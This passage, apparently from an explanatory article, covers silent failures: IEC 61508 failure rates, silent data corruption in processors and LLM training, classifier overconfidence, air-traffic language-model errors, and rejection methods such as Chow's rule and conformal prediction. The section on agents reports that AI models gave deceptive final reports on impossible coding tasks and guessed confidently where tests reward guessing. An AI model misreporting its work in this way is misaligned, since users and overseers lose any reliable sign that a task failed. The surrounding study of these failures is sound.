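A *dangerous failure* prevents the function from acting when it should. A *safe failure* makes the function act when it doesn't need to. The classification depends on what the function must do, as Lundteigen explains. A valve that won't close is a dangerous failure if safety requires it to close, but not if safety requires it to open. Safe failures can still be harmful, because unexpectedly stopping and restarting a large plant has risks.

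The standard also separates *detected* failures, which diagnostics reveal, from *undetected* ones. The worst are *dangerous undetected failures*, such as a shutdown valve that has rusted open. It looks the same as a working open valve, perhaps for months, until somebody tests it or needs it to close.

Engineers write λ for a failure rate, with S for safe, DD for dangerous detected and DU for dangerous undetected. Two ratios summarise how well a device reveals its own failures. *Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and the *safe failure fraction* (SFF) also counts safe failures in the device's favour:

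DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Take a controller with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Once a year technicians give it a full *proof test* and repair anything they find, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the controller has a hidden failure is zero. After *t* hours it is about λDU × *t*, and just before the next test it is about λDU × *T*. The average over the year is half of that. This is the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function won't work when somebody needs it:

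PFD ≈ λDU × *T* / 2

The standard divides these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*, from SIL 1 (between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹) to SIL 4 (between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴).

| Diagnostic coverage | λDU per hour | Average PFD | Fails about once in | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 23 demands | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 demands | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,300 demands | SIL 3 |

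The controller breaks down equally often in all three rows, so the improvement comes entirely from detecting failures sooner. More frequent proof tests have a similar effect. With no diagnostics, a monthly test would reduce the probability to about 3.7 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range.

### What the short formula leaves out

The short formula leaves out the time a device is out of service after a detected failure. In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand give a fuller version for a single device, which adds the rate of detected failures multiplied by the time needed to restore the device. At 99 per cent coverage and eight hours per repair, the probability rises from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. If repairs take three days, it rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is outside the SIL 3 range. Operators can avoid the extra risk by shutting the plant down during repairs. Otherwise,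 they knowingly run it without the failed protection.

The formula also assumes that the proof test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a pipeline shut-off with three pressure sensors, a controller and two valves, either of which can close the line. With perfect tests, the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777. A more careful allowance for *common-cause failures*, in which several redundant parts fail together for one reason, lowers that to 717. Realistic proof tests lower it to 295. The valve test in this example does not check for leaks, although internal leakage accounts for 15 per cent of valve failures, so a leaking valve can stay in service until its next overhaul. The system is still in the SIL 2 range, but its calculated risk reduction factor is more than 60 per cent lower than with perfect tests and the simpler allowance for common-cause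 failures.

Even before the adjustment, common causes account for about nine-tenths of the valve pair's failure probability in that example, because the calculation assumes that one dangerous valve failure in ten disables both valves.

The coverage figure is an estimate. Engineers go through a device part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and judge which of those failures the diagnostics would reveal, so the figure leaves out any failure they didn't think of. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the function is needed no more than about once a year. Functions that work continuously, such as steering, have limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

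IEC 61508 guards against optimistic failure estimates with *architectural constraints*, which cap the level a design can qualify for, whatever its calculated probability of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, explain that the cap depends on the safe failure fraction, how many dangerous failures the design can tolerate, and whether the device is simple and well understood. A device with a microprocessor usually counts as complex. A single complex device can qualify for SIL 3 if its safe failure fraction is at least 99 per cent, SIL 2 from 90 per cent and SIL 1 from 60 per cent, but for no level below that. So if the example controller is complex and has no safe failures, its version without diagnostics doesn't qualify for SIL 1, even though its calculated probability of failure is within the SIL 1 range.

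A device can meet the constraints more easily by tripping needlessly more often. Suppose it has one safe failure and one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, so its safe failure fraction is 50 per cent. If a redesign makes it trip needlessly nine times per million hours, the fraction rises to 90 per cent, although the device is no more likely to work when somebody needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether such rules could be "a false comfort", but they keep the rules as a record of good practice. The standard also offers a route that uses extensive field data instead of the fraction.

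### Random and systematic faults

The formula suits *random hardware failures*, in which a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. Engineers can estimate a failure rate from thousands of similar parts, and a repair returns the device to working order. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* therefore ties the SIL probability ranges to this kind of failure.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the design, the installation or the instructions. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, and only correcting the mistake prevents it. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector that works perfectly but may never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place. Replacing it with a new one of the same model wouldn't help. The detector would also pass a yearly proof test that blows smoke straight into it.

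All software faults are systematic, because a program doesn't wear out. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that a systematic fault copied across several components becomes a common-cause failure when those components operate under similar conditions, as happened on Ariane 5.

Diagnostic coverage is also hard to define for design faults. Engineers can list the ways a resistor fails and check which ones a diagnostic would catch. They can't do that for the bugs in their own program, because they would fix any bug they could list. Pataricza's slides use different measures for the two, faults per hour for electronics and faults per thousand lines of code (typically one to ten) for ordinary software. They show only question marks for AI.

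Some specialists calculate failure rates for software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats a program's behaviour as a random process, like a series of coin tosses or the arrival of calls at a switchboard. Even if the program is deterministic, the situations that trigger its bugs occur at random.

This is a reasonable way to think about a bug, but the resulting rate applies to the program only in a particular environment. If the sign classifier misreads snowy signs, it will fail much more often during an Oslo winter than in Lisbon. IEC 61508 handles systematic faults mainly by prescribing how carefully developers must work, and it requires more care at higher integrity levels.

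This limitation is a practical problem even for ordinary equipment. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to failures in operation, but manufacturers leave them out of their published failure rates. An engineer who puts a manufacturer's figure into the formula may therefore get an answer that omits most failures.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

Hardware can fail silently too. Most data-centre software relies on a broken processor to crash or report an error. In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) described processors that kept running but occasionally got a calculation wrong, which the industry calls *silent data corruption*.

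*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. The cores had passed the manufacturer's tests. The paper connects the problem with the shrinking features and growing complexity of modern chips. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors, whose own error reporting had missed the faults.

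A faulty core can defeat a check that runs on it. In one case that SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes from the Google paper, a core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when it decrypted them. An acceptance test that decrypted the data and compared them with the original would have passed on that core, but decrypting them on any other core produced gibberish.

*Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, describes a Facebook program that checked each file's size before decompressing it. This was a sensible plausibility check, but a processor fault sometimes gave valid files a size of zero, so decompression failed and entries went missing from a database.

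*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a similar, more recent rate of about one affected machine in 1,000 at Meta. Even this low rate matters when training a large language model, which can occupy thousands of processors for months. Google estimated in 2024 that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. The same run had 419 unexpected interruptions, so most of its failures were noisy. Neither company could count undetected corruptions.

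Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied what such errors do to a model using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy server and ran identical training on both, in a set-up where any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

On the worst server, nearly 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while some servers showed no errors in that experiment. When the team trained models from scratch, the parameters on the faulty servers drifted away from those on the healthy ones, even though the *loss*, the error score that developers watch during training, was almost the same on both.

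Most of this drift was probably harmless. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy server's no more than if the training data had been put in another order. But one server had a burst of errors near the end of fine-tuning, and its model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent. The same server produced ordinary models for two other tasks. A score of zero is obvious, but a loss of a few percentage points would be much harder to trace to a chip.

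Ma and colleagues tried to catch the errors with checksums, which add an extra row and column of totals to a matrix calculation, much as a parity bit summarises a stored number. The checksums did not detect the errors reliably. The team concluded that repeating the work may be the best solution, and suggested applying duplicate-and-compare to a sample. At each training step, a spare group of processors would repeat the work of one other group and compare the results. With 1,000 groups, this would add about 0.1 per cent more processors, but each group would be checked only once every 1,000 steps, so an intermittent fault could easily occur between checks. Close monitoring can also suppress a fault. One server made errors at every step under light monitoring but very few when the team checked it closely, probably because the checks reduced its workload.

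Altenbernd and colleagues looked for signs of corruption in the training itself. They flipped bits while training small language models, one bit position at a time. Computers store the numbers used in training in a form of scientific notation, and only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's size, measurably affected the loss. Some flips produced values that were not valid numbers. Others made the *gradient*, the calculated adjustment to the parameters, jump from a normal size of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. The team built a detector for suspicious updates and had the program repeat the latest training step when the detector flagged one.

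That is close to a recovery block, except that the program can retry with the same code because the fault is in the hardware and may not recur. It worked well in these experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, run on a single processor. But real corruption may be more complex than one flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most AI models, for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

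## Why do machine-learning components tend to fail silently?

When the road-sign classifier reads a snow-covered 30 sign as 80, none of the usual checks catches the error. Such failures happen because of how developers build models and because people can specify little of what a model should do.

### A classifier has an answer for everything

A conventional program can reject an input if a programmer thought to write a rule for it. A calculator returns an error when someone divides by zero. A plain road-sign classifier has no such rule, so it assigns a sign class to any image of the right size. Developers can add a "none of these" class, but then they need training images that cover the range of things that aren't road signs.

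Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, tested a standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. Its average confidence was 98 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs, 84 per cent on photographs of house numbers and 87 per cent on random noise, even though none of the ten classes could be right for house numbers or noise. Confidence was lower on these unfamiliar inputs, but not by enough for a threshold such as 70 per cent to reject most of them.

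A classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar image partly because the softmax formula only compares the raw scores with one another. If three possible signs get raw scores of 2, 1 and 1, the first gets a confidence of 0.58. Many networks consist of units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero, and far from the training data the scores of such a network change linearly with the input. Moving the input ten times further out then multiplies the scores by roughly ten. Scores of 20, 10 and 10 give a confidence of 0.9999, even though the image is now less like the training data. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, confidence in these networks approaches 1 as the input moves further out in almost any direction.

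Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a camera image can't move outwards forever, and the proof is only a partial explanation. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings, going back to 2016, against reading the score as a measure of knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) adds that the top score can be misleadingly large whether the answer is right or wrong.

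Training can reduce the problem. Tang and colleagues generated ambiguous images and trained the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes for these. Average confidence fell to 13 per cent on house numbers and to 10 per cent on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes. But the error rate on ordinary photographs rose from 5.8 to 7.5 per cent, and confidence was still 65 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other things. The method worked best on inputs that looked least like the training data. A snowy road sign looks a lot like the training data, so it is probably one of the harder cases.

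### Nobody can write down the right answer

An engineer needs something to compare an output with before calling it wrong. For a speed module, that can be a written requirement, such as "within 1 km/h of the true speed". According to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete.

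Training data covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. The training set has labels for 50,000 of them. Nearly all the others are visual noise, but there are still far more recognisable images than people could label. Developers have to assume that the model will classify similar images similarly, and sometimes it doesn't. The National Academies committee reprints a picture of a school bus that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled an ostrich after a change to its pixels that was invisible to people.

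A wrong rule may also fit the examples. The committee describes a system that was meant to distinguish bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If all of the bears and none of the dogs in the training and test photographs stand in snow, that rule gets a perfect score, and more photographs of the same kind won't reveal the error.

Training usually minimises the average error, so rare cases get little weight. If 1 per cent of the signs in a data set have snow on them, a model can misread all of them and still be 99 per cent accurate. Engineers might find such a gap in a program by reading it, but nobody knows how to find one by inspecting a model's millions of parameters.

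### The world changes and no part breaks

Suppose the sign classifier misreads 2 per cent of clean signs and 30 per cent of snowy ones. If 1 per cent of signs are snowy over the year, its overall error rate is 2.3 per cent. In a hard winter, when 40 per cent are snowy, the rate rises to 13.2 per cent:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%

Nothing in the car has changed since the summer, so if a technician reran the developers' test images, the model would get its original score. A badly placed smoke detector would likewise pass a test in which someone blew smoke straight into it.

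The National Academies committee says this often happens when a hospital uses a medical imaging system that developers trained on different patients at a university hospital. The committee also describes a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. Everyone can see a drone lose a race, but a hospital could take months to notice that its software was missing a few more tumours, because nobody has the correct answers until the patients come back.

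Developers can give each model a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. According to the committee, these detectors are never perfect. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so the detector can miss a new object that differs from the training data in other ways.

### Harm from a system that works as built

The car industry calls this kind of problem a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on performance that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that depend on sensing their surroundings. A *triggering condition*, such as snow on a sign, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. ISO notes that these problems are particularly relevant to machine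 learning.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies what can go wrong with a car's outward-looking sensors. Its examples illustrate the boundary between ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers performance limits. A light detector that has lost sensitivity has a hardware fault, so it belongs mainly under ISO 26262. A working sensor whose signal scatters in fog has reached a performance limit, so it belongs under ISO 21448. If a lens cracks and moisture then condenses in it, both standards are relevant.

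ISO concedes that one could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, which is little help if the function itself misreads snow-covered 30 speed-limit signs as 80. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that this separation forces engineers to keep two sets of analyses consistent. ISO currently lists the standard as due for revision.

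The distinction also shows why diagnostic coverage can mislead. A car could have 100 per cent coverage, detecting every hardware fault in its camera and computer, and still not detect a single misread sign. Engineers instead have to find the conditions that cause trouble and measure performance in each. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for learned detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner. It proposes a statistical test of whether a threshold that met its target in one condition still meets it in another.

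### Model error rates beside safety targets

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, deep learning cut the error rate from 26 per cent to under 3 per cent. The National Academies committee writes that 5 per cent still counts as excellent, and compares it with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. Error rates are higher for speech recognition in difficult conditions. *ATCCaps* (2026) tested a recogniser tuned for air-traffic radio and found word error rates of about 15 and 20 per cent on two sets of recordings. The *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

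| Component or requirement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers on ImageNet | Under 3% of images wrong |
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier (Tang and colleagues) | 5.8% of images wrong |
| Speech recogniser on air-traffic radio (*ATCCaps*) | 15–20% word error rate |
| SIL 1 function that acts on demand | Fails on 1–10% of demands |
| SIL 4 function that acts on demand | Fails on 0.001–0.01% of demands |
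| SIL 4 function that works continuously | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour |

These rates have different units, and the committee gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a classifier with a 3 per cent error rate would get 3,240 of them wrong. If every error were a dangerous failure, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow about one error in 11 trillion images.

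That calculation exaggerates the gap, because most misreadings do no harm and software can combine several images before it acts. But combining images has limited benefit, because software that misreads one of 30 images of the same snowy sign tends to misread the others too. A function that acts only on demand has an easier target, and failing on 3 per cent of demands would be in the SIL 1 range. However, that rate would have to hold for the demands the function faces in use, and results on benchmark photographs are weak evidence that it would. It is also hard to prove a very low error rate by testing.

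### Air-traffic instructions that lose the runway

An average score also hides which errors a model makes. Word error rate, for example, gives a wrong word in "good morning" the same weight as a wrong word in a runway number.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, measured the consequences in air traffic control. They gave eight language models transcripts of 500 real radio exchanges and asked them to identify the parts of each instruction, such as the aircraft's callsign, the runway, the altitude and any conditions. Five controllers had marked the correct answers. Because the models worked from text, they could not make speech-recognition errors.

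OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best among the models given no examples or extra training. Its *F1 score*, which combines the share of true items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, was 0.737 out of 1. But it recovered all the required parts for only 44.2 per cent of the instructions.

In one case, a controller told a flight with the callsign Norshuttle 4502 to climb to flight level 340 and be level by a waypoint called Kilnu. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled "kilnu norshuttle" as the waypoint and gave no callsign. Its F1 score for that instruction was 0.889, although the output didn't show which aircraft should climb.

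Chang and colleagues designed another score, in which minor successes can't make up for a serious omission. Each item *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, based on ratings by 40 controllers, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model recovers the item and 0 if it doesn't:

score = exp( Σ *w*ᵢ ln(10⁻⁵ + *m*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ )

Suppose an instruction contains a callsign (weight 1.0), a heading (0.8), a radio frequency (0.4) and the name of a control unit (0.2). If the model misses only the heading, an ordinary weighted average gives it 0.67, while this formula gives it 0.02. If it misses only the frequency, the scores are 0.83 and 0.15. In a separate check on 200 outputs, controllers' judgements of what was acceptable correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

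The 44.2 per cent figure makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it was, because the strict test also fails a model that puts the right words under a slightly wrong label. GPT-5.4 preserved the number in 86 of the 93 instructions with a numerical heading, often as part of a neighbouring phrase, where a person or a simple program could still have found it.

Other losses were more serious. Across the eight models, 3,330 of 5,864 required actions scored below 0.1, and in 61 per cent of those a single missed item caused the low score. About half the low-scoring actions lacked a condition, 22 per cent a callsign, 16 per cent a runway and 15 per cent an altitude. Some of these are labelling errors too. But "climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after River" are different instructions, and a model that drops "after River" still produces a clearance that looks normal.

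After extra training that gave more weight to the critical items, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recovered 60 per cent of instructions in full, up from 3 per cent. That was better than GPT-5.4 without such training, but it still left 40 per cent of instructions incomplete by the strict measure.

Adding speech recognition makes matters worse. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport, found that GPT-4o-mini got 16 per cent of clean transcripts entirely right. When the transcripts came from any of five speech recognisers, it got none entirely right. The recognisers were general-purpose and GPT-4o-mini was already an old model, so a tuned system would presumably do better.

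Tuning a speech recogniser can lower its average error rate without improving its accuracy on the words that matter most. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, added artificial speech to the training data of a recogniser for Daytona Beach airport. The word error rate fell from 26.1 to 21.9 per cent, but the number of callsigns the recogniser preserved in full also fell, from 79 to 76 out of 133. A change of three callsigns in one training run could easily be chance, but anyone who looked only at the word error rate would have expected more correct callsigns.

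### Language models and agents

A language model, like a classifier, produces an output for almost any input, and its output reads like something a competent person wrote. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed the images from questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. A missing image, much like a broken camera cable, ought to be an easy fault to signal.

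Language models fail silently partly because of how developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. On one set of hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong.

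Generated code can also fail silently. A program that puts a weight in pounds into a drug-dose formula meant for kilograms will print the wrong dose without an error message. Programmers rely on tests to catch such mistakes, but the tests have gaps. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined AI-written repairs to real software and found that 7.8 per cent of them had counted as correct on a popular benchmark while failing the software developers' own full set of tests. Nearly 30 per cent of the repairs that passed the benchmark behaved differently from the human programmers' version, though that doesn't always mean they were wrong.

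*Agents* are language models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites, and usually produce a report at the end. If the report is false, the user may have no other sign that the task failed. OpenAI gave its models impossible coding tasks, for instance ones where a necessary resource was missing. It judged 47.4 per cent of o3's responses and 16.5 per cent of GPT-5's to be deceptive. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rates were lower, at 4.8 and 2.1 per cent, but 2 per cent is still high for a system with many users.

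Later steps can make an error even harder to notice. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an agent's small misreading can become a change to someone's data or permissions. Many agents also save notes for later sessions, and they can later treat a mistake in those notes as established knowledge. Similarly, a memory chip can store a wrong speed with a valid parity bit, so the wrong value passes the parity check. The paper is a perspective and doesn't measure how often these agent errors happen.

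### Conventional software fails silently too

None of this is unique to machine learning. The flight computers on Qantas flight 72 accepted false data, and faulty processors at Google and Facebook returned wrong results when running ordinary programs. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty with automated driving comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. A hand-written program that looked for a red ring with a number inside it would also struggle with snow.

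The software around a model can also make it stop by withholding readings with low confidence scores. How well such rules work has to be tested. OpenAI's figures suggest that training can at least make some silent failures less common.

The remaining difference is mostly in what engineers can do about a wrong answer. The Ariane 5 investigators traced the crash to the conversion of a single number, and a programmer could have protected that conversion and shown that it would not overflow again. Nobody can point to the line of code that makes a model read a snowy 30 sign as an 80. Developers can add images of snowy signs to the training set and retrain the model, but this may change its answers to other images, so they have to repeat their tests.

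Errors are also part of a model's normal performance. A classifier with a 3 per cent error rate may be performing as it did in its developers' tests when it misreads a sign. A wrong output from a flight-control program, by contrast, comes from a bug or a broken part, and its developers will look for the fault.

The outputs of machine-learning components are also harder to check. A few lines of code can reject a physically impossible change of speed, but to check whether a sign really shows 80, the system needs another source of information, such as a map or a second component that can read the sign.

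### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee attributes the problem partly to a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Its main finding is that the two groups have "different methods, standards, and cultures", and it reports that they have very little contact.

Safety engineers start from a list of possible harms, define where a system may operate, and remove as much uncertainty as they can before anyone uses it. Machine-learning researchers tend to look for methods that work in many settings, and they often train on data collected for another purpose. What the data happened to cover then determines where their model works. The committee says these researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks.

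The committee asks developers to set a separate accuracy target for each situation, such as merging onto a motorway in rain, so that good results in common situations can't hide bad ones in rare situations. It asks safety engineers to accept components that are sometimes wrong and design around them. For example, if a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and try again from closer. The committee considers the gap between model error rates and safety targets "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", so the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

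## Can a model be made to withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong?

A system can compensate for a model's errors by discarding its doubtful answers. This is called *rejection*. Either the model declines to answer, or a monitor blocks the answer before anything acts on it. The road-sign software did this when it withheld a reading with a confidence score of 0.41.

Rejection is the closest thing machine learning has to a fail-stop processor, because it replaces a wrong output with a recognisable gap. But a fail-stop processor stays halted, whereas a classifier can reject one camera frame and answer on the next. The classifier also usually has only its input and its own scores to judge by, so each rejection is a guess that the answer is wrong. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, argue that rejection is still worthwhile because the surrounding system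 can plan for a missing answer. A car can check its map or alert the driver, and railway equipment already treats a component as broken if it produces no output for several cycles.

### Chow's rule

A model that withheld every answer would never be wrong, but it would be useless. How often it should withhold an answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with a missing one.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Delivering the answer then costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(error) on average. Withholding it costs *C*(withhold), whatever the answer would have been. So withholding is cheaper when

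(1 − *p*) × *C*(error) > *C*(withhold)

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *C*(withhold) / *C*(error)

Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, a model withholds an answer when its probability of being correct is below a threshold. If misreading a sign is 20 times as bad as withholding the reading, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If withholding is as bad as an error, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

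Suppose the sign classifier makes 1,000 readings, which fall into three groups:

| Probability of being right | Readings | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 16 |

If the system delivers every reading, it makes 31 errors, for a total penalty of 31 × 20 = 620. Withholding only the 40 worst readings reduces the total to 15 × 20 + 40 = 340. Chow's rule also withholds the middle group, which reduces it further to 9 × 20 + 100 = 280. Of the 100 readings the rule withholds, 78 were right, so a high share of needless rejections doesn't prove that a threshold is bad.

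Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose withholding an answer does 1 unit of harm, reading a 30 sign as 80 does 40 units, and reading an 80 sign as 30 does 4. If the classifier is 95 per cent sure of "80" and gives "30" the other 5 per cent, answering "80" does 0.05 × 40 = 2 units of harm on average. That is more than withholding does, so the system should withhold the answer. If it is 95 per cent sure of "30" instead, and gives "80" the other 5 per cent, answering "30" does only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units on average, so the system should answer.

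### Calibration

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is right, which a model's confidence score may not match. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the model is right, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses.

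Developers check calibration by grouping test images by score and counting the right answers in each group. If the scores are too high, a common repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one number before the softmax. They choose the number that best fits a set of labelled images held out of training. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 0.96, but after division by 2 they give 0.79. The order of the signs stays the same, so the classifier's best answer doesn't change, but its confidence may now fall below the threshold.

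Calibration holds on average, for images like the ones that developers used to measure it. The sign classifier misread 2.3 per cent of signs over the year but 30 per cent of snowy ones. If it gave every reading a score of 0.977, its scores would be calibrated over the year, but a threshold of 0.95 would withhold none of its readings, including the misread snowy signs. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence, which has no calibration error.

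### Out-of-distribution detection

Developers can add a novelty detector to a model to identify inputs unlike its training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector added to a road-sign classifier, for example, can reject a pizza advertisement without working out which sign it most resembles.

A system can measure how unfamiliar an input is in several ways. It can find the most similar training images and reject the input if even those differ greatly from it. It can also use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the kind of image it was trained on, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input. Other detectors check for unusual activity inside the classifier, or change the image slightly and test whether the answer changes.

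Developers usually set the detector's threshold using familiar images, for instance so that it rejects 5 per cent of them. That false-alarm rate should hold as long as the mix of familiar images stays the same. Developers cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the detector will reject, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a camera might record. The method assumes that unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in whatever the detector measures.

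False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 images it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, since a classifier can be right about an image unlike any in its training set.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the classifier's single answer with a list of possible answers long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. The method guarantees this rate mathematically.

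1. Developers set aside labelled images that played no part in training, say 999 of them.
2. For each image, they take the score that the classifier gave to the correct sign and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For each new image, the system lists every sign with a score of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

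If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among them all. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest, and in that case the right sign is on the list. With *n* images and a permitted miss rate of α, developers take the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If a reading scores 0.97 for "80" and 0.02 for "30", the list contains only "80", and the system can deliver that answer. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.40, the list contains both numbers, and the system can reject the reading. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor classifier produces long lists and many rejections.

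The method assumes that the new images and the set-aside ones come from the same mix, in no particular order. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, and it fails in a hard winter because the mix changes. Even when it holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all signs. If snow is rare enough, the list could meet the target while including the right sign for 95.3 per cent of clean signs and only 65 per cent of snowy ones.

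The guarantee also applies to all the lists taken together, so the error rate can be higher in a system that delivers only single answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images get a list of two signs, and each of those lists includes the right sign. The 50 permitted misses could then all fall among the 900 single answers, and 5.6 per cent of the delivered readings would be wrong.

Strict targets also require a lot of data. To allow only one miss in a million, developers need at least 999,999 labelled images. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by listing every sign.

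### Fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar and colleagues tested how well rejection works with methods that safety engineers would recognise. They call a classifier with a rejection mechanism a *fail-controlled classifier* and sort its outputs by whether the classifier was right and whether the mechanism let the answer through. These are their results for one classifier that looked for attacks in records of network traffic, scaled to 1,000 records:

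| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 752 | 25 |
| Rejected | 125 | 98 |

Without rejection, the classifier would have made 123 errors. The mechanism stopped 98 of them, so its coverage, in the engineers' sense, was about 79 per cent. It rejected 223 records, of which 43.9 per cent would have been answered wrongly.

The paper describes nine designs. Five of them add a check to a single classifier:

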